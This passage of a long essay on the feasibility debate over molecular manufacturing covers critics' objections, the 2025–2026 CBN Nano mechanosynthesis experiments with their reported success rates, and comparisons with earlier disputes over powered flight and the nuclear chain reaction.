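Moriarty's more general argument concerned surfaces. Atoms at a freshly cut crystal surface have unused bonds because they lack neighbours on one side. On many materials, these atoms shift and pair up, so the surface no longer has the pattern of the crystal beneath it. Chemists call this surface reconstruction. If a machine is programmed to add an atom at the next site in the crystal's pattern, that site may no longer exist.

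In a discussion on Soft Machines, Moriarty therefore set three conditions for a workable material. It must have almost no unused bonds at its surface, its bonds must be strong and point in definite directions, and the energy barrier between one site and the next must be high enough to keep an atom where it is placed. An atom on a surface vibrates about 10¹³ times a second, and each vibration is a chance to hop. For it to stay put for an hour on average at room temperature, the barrier must be about 38 *kT*, or roughly one electronvolt. Many metal atoms on metal surfaces face much lower barriers, as did the xenon atoms in Eigler's letters, which he needed extreme cold to keep in place.

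Diamond and silicon pass these tests if a layer of hydrogen caps their surfaces. Moriarty expected a limited number of mechanosynthesis steps to work on either. That was a good forecast, since CBN Nano Technologies reported success on hydrogen-capped silicon in 2026. But Moriarty denied that the method would extend to most of the periodic table.

Phoenix's side found this puzzling. An advocate asked in Foresight Institute's *MNT Soft Machines debate continues* why molecular machines should be unable to make a material that can exist. One answer is that each intermediate stage of construction has to stay stable until the next atom is added. A stone arch is stable once complete, but without support it would collapse at nearly every earlier stage. Masons use scaffolding, and a molecular builder might too, but building the scaffolding would require its own reactions.

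Moriarty's argument is strong against the promise in *Engines of Creation* of tools that could use almost any reactive molecule known to chemists, but much weaker against *Nanosystems*. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he later called Drexler's choice of materials in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever". He also said that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. Moriarty remained sceptical about making large objects out of arbitrary materials.

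### "If x doesn't work, we'll try y"

Moriarty was most frustrated that his opponents could always change the example. He had picked out one reaction in *Nanosystems* in which two tools approach a single carbon atom at right angles. One comes from the side to weaken the carbon's bond to a hydrogen atom, and the other comes from above to pull the hydrogen away. Real tips are much too blunt for this. Good diamond tips of the time had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and Moriarty calculated that even a 1-nanometre tip would get in the way of the other. By Moriarty's account, Drexler answered that the reaction was not fundamental and that another could replace it.

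Jones replied that every discarded system takes the project further from a machine that can build any structure chemistry allows. He was right about that ambition, but defenders can legitimately switch examples when arguing that some machine of this kind can exist, because one working set of reactions would be enough. Critics may fairly ask how many alternatives there are and whether anyone has checked them. If defenders always propose another system and never test one, their claim cannot be proved wrong and is not very informative.

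Hal Finney, a regular participant in these discussions, made a better defence on Soft Machines. He wrote that the chapter describes a mature factory that would make its own tips, so the bluntness of present-day tips doesn't matter, and a critic would have to show that no sufficiently narrow tip could ever be stable. Finney and Moriarty could both be right, because Finney was talking about what physics permits and Moriarty about what a laboratory could do next.

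They also disagreed about how far an engineer can ignore the chemistry. Phoenix, a software developer by training, wanted to treat the basic reactions as a black box and design the factory on top of them, as a programmer writes code without thinking about transistors. He argued that above a few nanometres many mechanical properties no longer depend on the details. This argument is reasonable for the stiffness of a beam but weaker for joining two blocks, because whether they bond depends on the atoms on their faces, and the reactions that built the blocks determine which faces are available.

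Moriarty set out seven steps that a first demonstration would need. A tip would remove a hydrogen atom from a chosen site. The operator would then swap that tip for a second tool, find the same site again, place carbon there, and recharge the tool for another round. He thought even a simplified version with two tips was "hopelessly optimistic" within five years, and wrote in Soft Machines' *Debating Radical Nanotechnology* that the tips were a bigger weakness than the microscopes that held them.

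Phoenix said afterwards that he had conceded points too easily. Moriarty said that reading *Nanosystems* more closely had made him a firmer critic. Jones concluded that claims of a very short timetable were "simply not credible", and the sceptics were clearly right about this. One reader recalled that Phoenix's organisation had expected the first diamond nanofactory by 2025 at the latest, and possibly as early as 2010. But unlike the Drexler–Smalley letters, the exchange ended with an agreement. Moriarty and Freitas would work together on the basic chemistry and submit any results, good or bad, to a refereed journal.

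### Jones on water, heat and sticky surfaces

Jones approached the problem from soft-matter physics, the study of materials such as polymers and gels. He thought Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from living cells. He argued in a comment in The New Atlantis that physics in water at the nanoscale is quite different from physics in the familiar world, so biological machines work on different principles from factories.

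Water molecules strike a protein from all sides, and because the protein is so small, the impacts don't cancel out. The resulting movement, called Brownian motion, carries a protein 10 nanometres across by its own width in about a microsecond. Water is also effectively very thick at that scale, so a part stops almost as soon as the force on it stops. These conditions would hinder a shrunken gearbox placed in a cell, but the cell's own machinery makes use of them. Proteins change shape as they are jostled, and many molecular motors work by allowing random movement in one direction and blocking it in the other.

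Surfaces also matter more at this scale. About one atom in twenty lies at the surface of a diamond cube 10 nanometres across, compared with more than one in four for a cube 2 nanometres across. Two 10-nanometre diamond cubes with flat faces a nanometre apart attract each other with a force tens of billions of times the weight of either cube. Self-assembly in water makes use of this attraction, but the designer of a machine with sliding parts has to overcome it.

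Drexler can reply that the mature nanofactory contains no water. In a vacuum, no surrounding molecules strike the parts, the spring calculation gives the stiffness they need to cope with their own heat, and a designer can calculate surface forces and balance them. This is a good answer to the objection that Brownian motion would wreck the machine, but it weakens his best evidence, the example of living cells, because cells show only that molecular machinery works in water.

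Jones put his doubts to a wider audience in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones could have agreed with most of that, since he later told Open Philanthropy that nobody knew how to get from soft machines to hard ones, but that he could not rule it out on any specific technical ground. His claim that no route existed yet is much easier to defend than Smalley's "never".

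### From the toolset to the laboratory

Experimenters had meanwhile been doing chemistry with microscope tips for their own reasons. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with hydrogen and used current from a tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, leaving a pattern that survived at room temperature. The National Research Council chapter describes how physicists in Australia then used the method to place single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal, as a step towards a quantum computer. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and his colleagues used an STM to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

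Moriarty used "mechanosynthesis" only for reactions driven by a chosen molecular tool, so he didn't count removing hydrogen with a current or an electric field. A group in Osaka had come closer in 2003, when it used mechanical contact alone to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But at a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet taken a hydrogen atom off diamond with such a tool. He asked the technology's supporters to confirm that "not one experiment has been done" and to explain how that fit with their statement that there were no showstoppers.

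Supporters spent the next three years on plans and calculations. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, which helps run several US national laboratories, published a roadmap that covered both microscope tips and biological molecules as starting points. In May 2008 Freitas and Merkle published *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The paper, about a hundred pages long, comes closest to answering Smalley's "very, very short list". It specifies nine kinds of tool, made only of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, and the reactions they could use to build diamond. According to diyhpl.us' *Molecular manufacturing*, the paper also explains how to make the simplest tips with ordinary instruments, then use those tips to make the rest.

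The toolset was an advance on *Nanosystems* because it turned "suitably chosen" reactions into a list that a laboratory could work through. Freitas and Merkle worked out the reactions using quantum-chemical calculations, which they also used to look for unwanted side reactions at each step. Based on these calculations, they expected high reliability at 80 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and only moderate reliability at room temperature.

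The same year, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years to attempt it. This arrangement was close to ideal, because a public funder was paying a declared sceptic to test the advocates' proposal with their co-operation.

His experiments on diamond stalled almost at once. After ten months his group had only a few blurred AFM images of the surface, and an experimenter who can't see individual atoms can't tell whether a reaction has worked. Part of the trouble was preparing the surface. Silicon only has to be heated to about 1,200 °C with an electric current, and it then cools into wide, atomically flat terraces. Good diamond surfaces take far more work. The tips caused even more trouble. On silicon, an operator can restore a blunt tip by pushing it gently into the surface, where it picks up a new silicon point. Diamond is too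 hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it and then bring it back.

The group switched to silicon and had much more success. Pairs of atoms on a silicon surface lean to one side or the other, and Moriarty's team learned to flip them with a tip, using force alone. This was controlled mechanical chemistry on a strongly bonded solid, but it added no atoms and built nothing. The tools in Freitas and Merkle's list remained untested. Ten months of failure on diamond is strong evidence that diamond was a poor place to start, but very little evidence about whether the reactions would work, because nobody got far enough to try one.

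The federal government funded a related experiment in 2018, twelve years after the National Research Council had asked for demonstrations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes a two-year project under James Gimzewski at the University of California, Los Angeles. He proposed to address the tip problem directly by reversing the usual roles. The microscope would lower its tip to a highly reactive molecule fixed on a surface. The molecule would then pull unwanted atoms off the tip one at a time until the tip had the right shape. The department wrote that earlier mechanosynthesis had produced only flat structures, and that it eventually wanted systems with many tips working in parallel.

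Its milestones show that the field was still at an early stage. The team was to form the reactive molecule in 2019, use it to image the tip in 2020, and remove some atoms from the tip the same year. Even if all of this had succeeded, the technique would have been far too slow to build large objects. A typical scanning probe microscope weighs about two kilograms and might carry out ten automated operations a second. If each operation added one carbon atom, the instrument would need about 300 million billion years to add its own weight in carbon.

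### Neighbouring fields that grew

Several related fields did very well in these years, and their researchers did not have to defend the idea of a nanofactory. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape by adding short strands that pin it in place. Laboratories around the world soon took up the method, called DNA origami. Chemists who built molecular motors and switches won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The 2024 prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting how natural ones fold.

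All three are close to the route that Drexler proposed in 1981, and he welcomed them as progress. They grew because each stage gave researchers something to publish or use. Adam Marblestone, then at MIT and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made this point in its *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). He said that scientists have reasons to pursue short-term results, so the design of molecular systems had advanced almost at random, through separate groups following their own interests. He doubted that a central programme would have done better, and said it might have missed discoveries such as DNA origami.

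This success confirms Drexler's 1981 argument that people could learn to design molecular parts, but by 2024 nobody had used proteins or DNA to build even a first component of the hard, dry machinery described in *Nanosystems*. The growth of these fields also shows that ambitious molecular engineering could attract money and good people if the early steps worked, which weakens one excuse for the lack of progress elsewhere.

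### No consensus

Open Philanthropy looked into molecular manufacturing in 2015 and found no proof that it was either feasible or impossible. Its staff spoke to Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. Most thought it plausible that some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, and none suggested that the exchange with Smalley had settled anything. Marblestone said that the basic idea was compatible with known physics and that nobody had disproved it, although many of the details might be wrong.

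This was a brief investigation, and Open Philanthropy did not try to judge the technical arguments itself. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it up, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The sample was also small, with five people, two of them advocates. But it included the two critics who knew the proposal best, and neither called it impossible. These critics disputed the range of materials, the route from soft machines to hard ones, and the timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a powerful version might take as little as a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Neither condition was met, so the decade that has passed since doesn't test the forecast.

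The field had very little money. Open Philanthropy's table of its organisations shows that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013. The Foresight Institute took in about $814,000. Jones estimated that £10 million a year for ten years would be enough to make progress.

Sceptics still had plenty of evidence in 2023. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, build complex structures with it and run the process in parallel by about that date, with commercial nanofactories following by 2030. It had completed none of these stages. Its publications were almost all calculations, book chapters or patent applications, and its one experimental partner had abandoned work on diamond more than a decade earlier without placing any carbon atoms. Almost no new papers on the subject had appeared since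 2013. Judging by the journals, it was fair to call that line of research dead, though a Canadian company was by then paying for experiments on silicon.

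## 2025 and 2026: carbon placed and bonded by mechanical positioning

By 2023 much of the research on mechanosynthesis had moved out of the journals and into a company, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa. Damian Allis, a chemist there, writes in the Somewhereville blog post *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* that the last academic papers in this line appeared in 2011 and that patent applications then took their place. The company published its first experimental paper on molecular tools, by Taleana Huff and colleagues, in August 2025. Four months later it published the first of several papers in which its researchers used such tools to make and break chosen bonds. The long gap in publication was therefore weaker evidence against the proposal than it seemed, because outsiders could not tell whether the work had been abandoned or was continuing in secret.

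### A banknote printer pays for the test

In Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Allis traces the company back to 2008, when he joined Nanofactory Corporation with two of the best-known advocates of diamond-based nanotechnology. He doesn't name them, but Freitas and Merkle are the obvious candidates. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, later bought the firm, in 2017 by Allis's account. In July 2019, Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* dated the purchase of a California firm's nanotechnology assets to a little over a year earlier.

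That month the Canadian government contributed C$40 million from its Strategic Innovation Fund to a five-year, C$220 million project. BetaKit, citing the *Ottawa Citizen*, reported that the banknote company would pay the other C$180 million itself. Global Trade Alert's *Canada* values the government's share at US$30.2 million. At that rate, the whole budget is about US$166 million, somewhat more than the £100 million over ten years that Jones had thought would be enough to make progress.

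The company wanted security features that counterfeiters could not copy, and it expected the market for printed documents to shrink. Its senior vice-president, Gordon McKechnie, gave another reason in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification with $220-million nanotechnology R&D* (Henderson, 2019). He said people had discussed the idea since the 1950s, but "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it". A family-owned firm could fund the work without first persuading a panel of chemists. The decisive money for the electron-lens corrector also came from outside the usual research agencies, although the government paid nearly a fifth of the Ottawa project's cost.

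The minister claimed more for the project than the company did. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the project would be the first in the world to carry out atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale, which is level 4. McKechnie told the Ottawa Business Journal that the company still had to prove the principle. He called the project "a big gamble" and expected to establish that it was possible "within the next year or two". The first published demonstration came more than six years later, though the researchers may have succeeded well before they published.

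### A microscope turned upside down

An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample. The operator seldom knows which atoms are at the end of the tip, and the end can change whenever it touches something. Bad tips had been one of the main reasons Moriarty's work on diamond stalled. CBN's researchers avoided the problem by swapping the positions of the tip and the flat surface. In their "inverted-mode" microscope, the moving probe carries a flat patch of silicon to build on, and molecules standing upright on the sample below serve as the sharp tips. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so the tips all have the same structure. Gimzewski's project in Los Angeles had proposed a similar reversal in 2018.

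To make the probe, Barrera and colleagues etched a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heated it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunted the point and left a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, which they then capped with hydrogen.

Each tool is a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at a corner. Three flexible legs hold the cage to the silicon sample. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom that keeps the pair from reacting too early. Huff and colleagues had worked out the design rules on a simpler molecule. For example, the body should be rigid, and the legs should be flexible and must fit the spacing of the silicon atoms underneath.

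When the probe passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule and the instrument records an image of the probe's surface. Cowie and colleagues used the following procedure to place a pair of carbon atoms:

1. The operator chooses a molecule that gives a sharp image of the building site. Voltage pulses then remove two hydrogen atoms from the site, one on each side of the trough between two rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms with unused bonds.
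2. Away from the site, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The image changes in a characteristic way. Barrera and colleagues saw the same change after shining ultraviolet light on the molecules, which breaks bonds between carbon and iodine.
3. The operator lines up the exposed carbon with the midpoint between the two unused bonds, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the automatic height control.
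4. The probe approaches the molecule and withdraws, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, and the operator takes an image after every approach. Once the two are close enough, the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the probe withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the silicon and folds down, so that its other end bonds to the second silicon atom.
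5. The operator moves to a fresh molecule, with its iodine cap still on, and uses it to inspect the result.

The fourth step makes this mechanosynthesis. No current flows, and heat contributes almost nothing because the instrument runs at about 4 kelvin. In Barrera and colleagues' calculation for removing a hydrogen atom, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the reaction when the surfaces are slightly too far apart, but it shrinks as they move closer and eventually vanishes.

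This procedure covers most of the demonstration that Moriarty had outlined to Phoenix, but it does not recharge used tools. Each molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and the operator then moves to another.

### What the counts record

The company's papers report the following results:

| Operation | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99% |
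| Remove it from the intended position | 20 of 28 | 71% | 53–85% |
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

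The first two rows describe the same 28 trials. Barrera and colleagues report only the 27 successful hydrogen removals in their main text, but they add in the supplement that seven of those atoms came from the wrong position. In the one outright failure, the tool broke, the next approach went too deep, and a large area lost its hydrogen. Removing a hydrogen atom was therefore much more reliable than removing the intended one. Removing a second hydrogen atom to complete a pair of unused bonds worked in all 24 attempts, 21 of them in the right place. These were early tests, and the operators could sometimes shift a misplaced unused bond to the neighbouring atom by scanning over it.

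An approach that changes nothing does not count as a failure in these experiments, because the operator then goes a little deeper. The counts therefore measure how often a reaction gave the intended product once an approach had changed something, not how many approaches it took.

Using the carbon procedure, Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also built two four-carbon chains side by side. The structures survived days of imaging, and some single pairs lasted for weeks. The most common identified fault, which occurred in nine of 351 reactions, was that the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surrounding surface instead of delivering its carbon.

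The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it delivered carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The carbon it delivered could settle in any of three arrangements. On the hydrogen-capped surface, only the two silicon atoms the operator had uncovered were ready to bond. Much of the success there therefore came from preparing the site, which left fewer ways for the placement to fail.

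Blue and colleagues then turned the unwanted reaction into a useful one. They replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and fitted shorter legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind. They attribute this to replacing a single atom, but they also changed the legs, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A run of 163 successes is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

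In some cases the new tool left an extra loose silicon atom on the surface, and the operators showed that they could remove it in a further step, a simple form of error correction. They then cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms one after another at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

### Identifying a molecule from its image

An STM measures electric current and does not directly identify chemical elements, so the researchers had to infer what they had built. For the carbon pairs, Cowie and colleagues compared their images with simulated ones, ruled out known surface defects and other arrangements of the pair, and checked that images of the used tool had changed as expected. Their simulation of the reaction also predicted this product.

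The company has also made the carbon pairs by a different method. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) placed acetylene, a molecule with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and used electrons from an ordinary metal tip to drive off the hydrogen. What remained looked like the pairs that the molecular tools had delivered, and it could switch between the same three arrangements. Because this method does not use the molecular tools, a mistake in interpreting them is unlikely to have affected both results. But both studies rely on matching images to simulations, and for one form of acetylene the match was poor.

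The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker. Nobody had reported this structure before, and the company has not described a second way to make it. The simulated image contains a dark line that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. The chain is still the most plausible product, since its calculated energy is more than two electronvolts below that of the alternatives.

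All of these experiments come from one company, which has a financial interest in the outcome. Blue and colleagues declare patents and treat the underlying data as company property, although academics may ask for it. They also publish a full recipe for the silicon-removing tool, so another laboratory could make it. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, a talk Thanabalasingam gave to Canadian physicists in June 2026, still listed the Barrera paper as submitted for peer review. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, listed the Huff paper the same way. The detailed failure counts make the work more credible, but replication by a laboratory with no stake in the result would add more credibility than another paper from the company.

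Reactions outside the company have varied with the writer's ambitions for the technology. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) judged that precise placement was becoming more practical but that Drexler's vision was still far from reality. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* on the engineering site Hackaday, called the carbon work "another step closer". *Mechanosynthesis*, in the cryonics newsletter Biostasis, found substantial support for Drexler's central claim but listed independent replication among the open questions. Allis went furthest, writing in Somewhereville that the company had resolved the feasibility debate. None of these is an independent review by a surface scientist.

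### From four steps to a million

The pattern of two four-carbon chains takes four successful deliveries in a row. Multiplying the four measured rates gives the chance of completing it without a fault:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

Because the last step has had only 32 trials, the true figure could plausibly be from a little under 60% to a little over 80%. The calculation also assumes that both sites are ready. If the operator had to prepare them mechanically, at the rates in Barrera and colleagues' early tests, each pair of unused bonds would be prepared correctly about 62% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole job would fall to roughly 27%. Voltage pulses are the practical way to prepare the sites for now, although they make that step electrical.

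A million such deliveries would supply enough carbon for a cube of diamond about 22 nanometres across, far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. If errors could not be repaired, an even chance of completing a million steps correctly would require an error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million per step, and a 90% chance would require at most about one in 9.5 million. The carbon experiments had a combined error rate of about one in 15 (24 errors in 351 reactions), which is roughly 100,000 times too high for an even chance and 650,000 times too high for a 90% chance.

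If the operator could detect and undo every error, though, a million steps would need only about 1.07 million attempts at the present rate. The microscope already allows inspection after each step, but the operator still needs a reliable way to undo mistakes. Blue and colleagues showed one for stray silicon atoms, and MacLean and colleagues suggest that electrical pulses might move a misplaced carbon pair into the right arrangement. Neither method would restore an area that had lost all its hydrogen.

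The steps are also done one at a time. Even at ten minutes each, a million steps would take 19 years. They would use up a million tool molecules, which the operator must spread out so that their images don't overlap. If each tool needs a patch 50 nanometres square, about 28,000 fit in an area of 10 by 7 micrometres, which is about the range of one of the company's microscopes. A million-step product would then use up about 36 such areas, unless somebody learned to recharge the tools.

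The experiments were done at about 4 kelvin, so they are a limited test of Drexler's own figures and don't show whether a stiff arm can work accurately in a warm factory. Cooling a tool from room temperature to 4 kelvin reduces its shaking by a factor of nearly nine and also suppresses unwanted reactions. An unwanted reaction whose barrier is 0.1 electronvolts higher than that of the intended one is only about 50 times rarer at room temperature, but at 4 kelvin heat would essentially never cause it. Errors still occurred in the experiments, even with so little heat. Cowie and colleagues suspect sideways bending of the tool, imperfect aim, or hydrogen atoms crossing the gap by quantum tunnelling, which lets a light atom pass through an energy barrier instead of over it.

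### Smalley's objections after the experiments

The fat-fingers objection fails for these reactions because a single tool made the bond while the crystal held the surrounding silicon atoms in place. Smalley had thought that a machine would need to control every atom near the reaction. The new work extends Ho and Lee's 1999 single-tip experiment to strong bonds with silicon, bonds between carbon atoms, and hundreds of trials. Crowding can still cause problems. Cowie and colleagues think that the tool may sometimes have bonded to the neighbouring finished chain in the last step. The lower success rate in that step could be due to chance, but a tool building a dense three-dimensional structure would have many more neighbours to avoid.

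The sticky-fingers objection also fails as a general rule, although stickiness is real. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon pair bonds slightly more strongly to the tool (5.20 electronvolts) than to the silicon (5.14). From those numbers alone, one might expect the tool to keep the pair, yet it released it more than nine times in ten. On bare silicon, the same tool released the pair only about half the time, and the redesigned tool never did. Designers can evidently make a tool more or less sticky, but they can't yet predict the result from bond strengths alone, so they will have to test each new combination. Biostasis calls both of Smalley's problems "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", which is fair for the reactions tested so far.

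Smalley had also argued that precise chemistry of this kind needs something like an enzyme, and therefore water. These tools work in a vacuum without enzymes and make strong bonds at sites chosen in advance, so his argument is wrong. The experiments do not test his calculation that a single assembler would need millions of years to make a useful amount of anything. Answering that objection would require machines that build more machines, and chemists made all the tools for these experiments in flasks.

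His last objection, that the list of reliable reactions would be "very, very short", still stands. These papers report four main reactions: taking hydrogen off silicon, taking silicon off silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon, and joining a second pair to the first. All four take place on the same kind of crystal, and none of them makes diamond, for which Freitas and Merkle's proposed toolset needs nine kinds of tool. According to Biostasis, the company's conference abstracts suggest that carbon groups containing hydrogen will come next. Allis is right that the experiments answer Smalley's "never", but they don't show whether the list will grow long enough to build anything useful. So far the results best fit Moriarty's forecast of a few workable steps on a suitable surface.

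## 1901 to 2026: how four other disputes were settled

Drexler published his first paper on molecular manufacturing in 1981, and the first strong experimental evidence on mechanosynthesis with purpose-built tools appeared 44 years later. Four other feasibility disputes produced clearer answers, most of them much faster. The proposers were right about the main point in the disputes over powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and quantum error correction, and almost certainly wrong in the one over cold fusion.

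### Powered flight

The doubters' best argument came from the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

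His arithmetic is right. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so the larger machine can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. But it then needs about 11 times the power, and Newcomb reckoned that an engine twice the size would produce less than eight times as much. Any fixed design therefore has a size above which it can't fly. The argument doesn't establish what that size is, and Newcomb never calculated it for a machine carrying a person.

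When Newcomb predicted a machine that could lift an insect, there had been evidence for five years that the limit was higher than he thought. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models for up to 4,200 feet, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. Langley's larger models had wings up to 14 feet across.

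Enthusiasts cited birds as an existence proof for flying machines. Newcomb replied, in an essay of October 1903 reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, that a man is heavier than any bird that flies, and that even a condor struggles to fly after a large meal. The objection was fair, but Otto Lilienthal's gliders were better evidence than birds because they had carried a man. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute recalled finding the courage to test full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown it could be done. Lilienthal's many landings also answered Newcomb's question of how a flyer could slow down without falling.

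Alexander Graham Bell had observed that an inventor could escape the scaling law by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb conceded this, the most important point, and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout". The law therefore no longer ruled out human flight, just as Scherzer's theorem about round lenses did not rule out a sharper microscope. Yet Newcomb concluded that the case against long-distance flight with known materials was about as complete as a physical demonstration can be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later quoted that verdict against him.

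Wilbur and Orville Wright flew on 17 December 1903, less than two months after the essay appeared. Their two cloth-covered wings were braced together with struts and wire, which made them stiff without the light, rigid metal sheet that Newcomb had thought necessary. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet. They spent less than $1,000 of their own money on the work, according to *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, by their authorised biographer, Fred Kelly. Langley's full-sized machine, which failed that same autumn, had cost $73,000, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The War Department had supplied $50,000 of it.

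Acceptance took almost five years. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, beside a public road and an electric railway. The local newspapers printed almost nothing. The brothers had invited reporters in 1904, but the engine ran badly and the machine went only about 60 feet. One or two reporters came back the next day, and none returned after that. A Dayton city editor later told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it".

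Anyone willing to travel could have checked the Wrights' claims. In December 1905 a member of the French Aero Club cabled his family in Ohio, asking for an investigation. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, went to Dayton, questioned a banker's family and the neighbouring farmers, and left convinced. The club argued over his report, and most members still didn't believe it. *The Wrights*, an account by the Henry Ford museum, attributes the doubts to the brothers' secrecy, while Kelly blames other people's incredulity. Both probably contributed. The Wrights flew in an open field, but they asked visitors not to take photographs and then made no flights in 1906 or 1907.

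Wilbur ended the argument on 8 August 1908 by flying at a racecourse near Le Mans. According to American Heritage, French designers had treated an aeroplane as a winged motor car to be steered through the sky. Wilbur showed them that his could bank, turn and circle. The spectators included several French aviators who knew how hard this was, and one of them, René Gasnier, asked, "Who now can doubt that the Wrights have done all they claim?"

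Ernest Archdeacon, who led the French opposition to the Wrights, gave in less gracefully. At least five books on early flight say he apologised for having accused them of bluffing, but *Ernest Archdeacon Didn't Say That* (2026) traces the apology to a journalist, François Peyrey. Archdeacon himself told the *New York Herald* that French machines were superior because they had wheels and could take off without a rail. He no longer disputed that the Wrights could fly, only that their machine was practical.

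The US Army used a more formal test. Its 1908 contract offered $25,000 for a machine that could carry two people for an hour, reach 40 miles an hour and hold enough fuel for 125 miles. The Wrights had met some of these conditions when a propeller cracked on 17 September. The National Archives' *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (2019) recounts that the crash killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The crash confirmed Newcomb's warning that a mechanical failure in the air could be fatal, but it did not reopen the question of whether people could fly. The Army bought its aeroplane the following year. By then the dispute had moved to whether flight could work at a useful scale and cost, which is level 4 of the five-level scale. Smithsonian magazine's *Don't Let Your Money Fly Away* describes a 1909 warning to investors that commercial flight might not pay.

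### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, records his warning to people who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Newspapers reported a more careful version, limited to the means and knowledge available at the time.

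He had a good argument. A proton accelerated through 500,000 volts can split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million electronvolts, 34 times the energy the proton carried. But nearly all protons miss. Experimenters were finding that roughly one in a hundred million hit, and at that rate the process uses about three million times as much energy as it releases.

This rules out power from any process in which the experimenter has to supply every projectile, but not from a reaction that produces its own. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, thought of that exception soon after reading about Rutherford's remark. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons.

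Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he couldn't name an element that behaved this way, and parts of his scheme relied on particles that nobody had observed, so physicists who ignored him before 1939 were reasonable to do so. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing fact in December 1938, when they found that neutrons split uranium. Within months several laboratories had shown that the splitting releases further neutrons.

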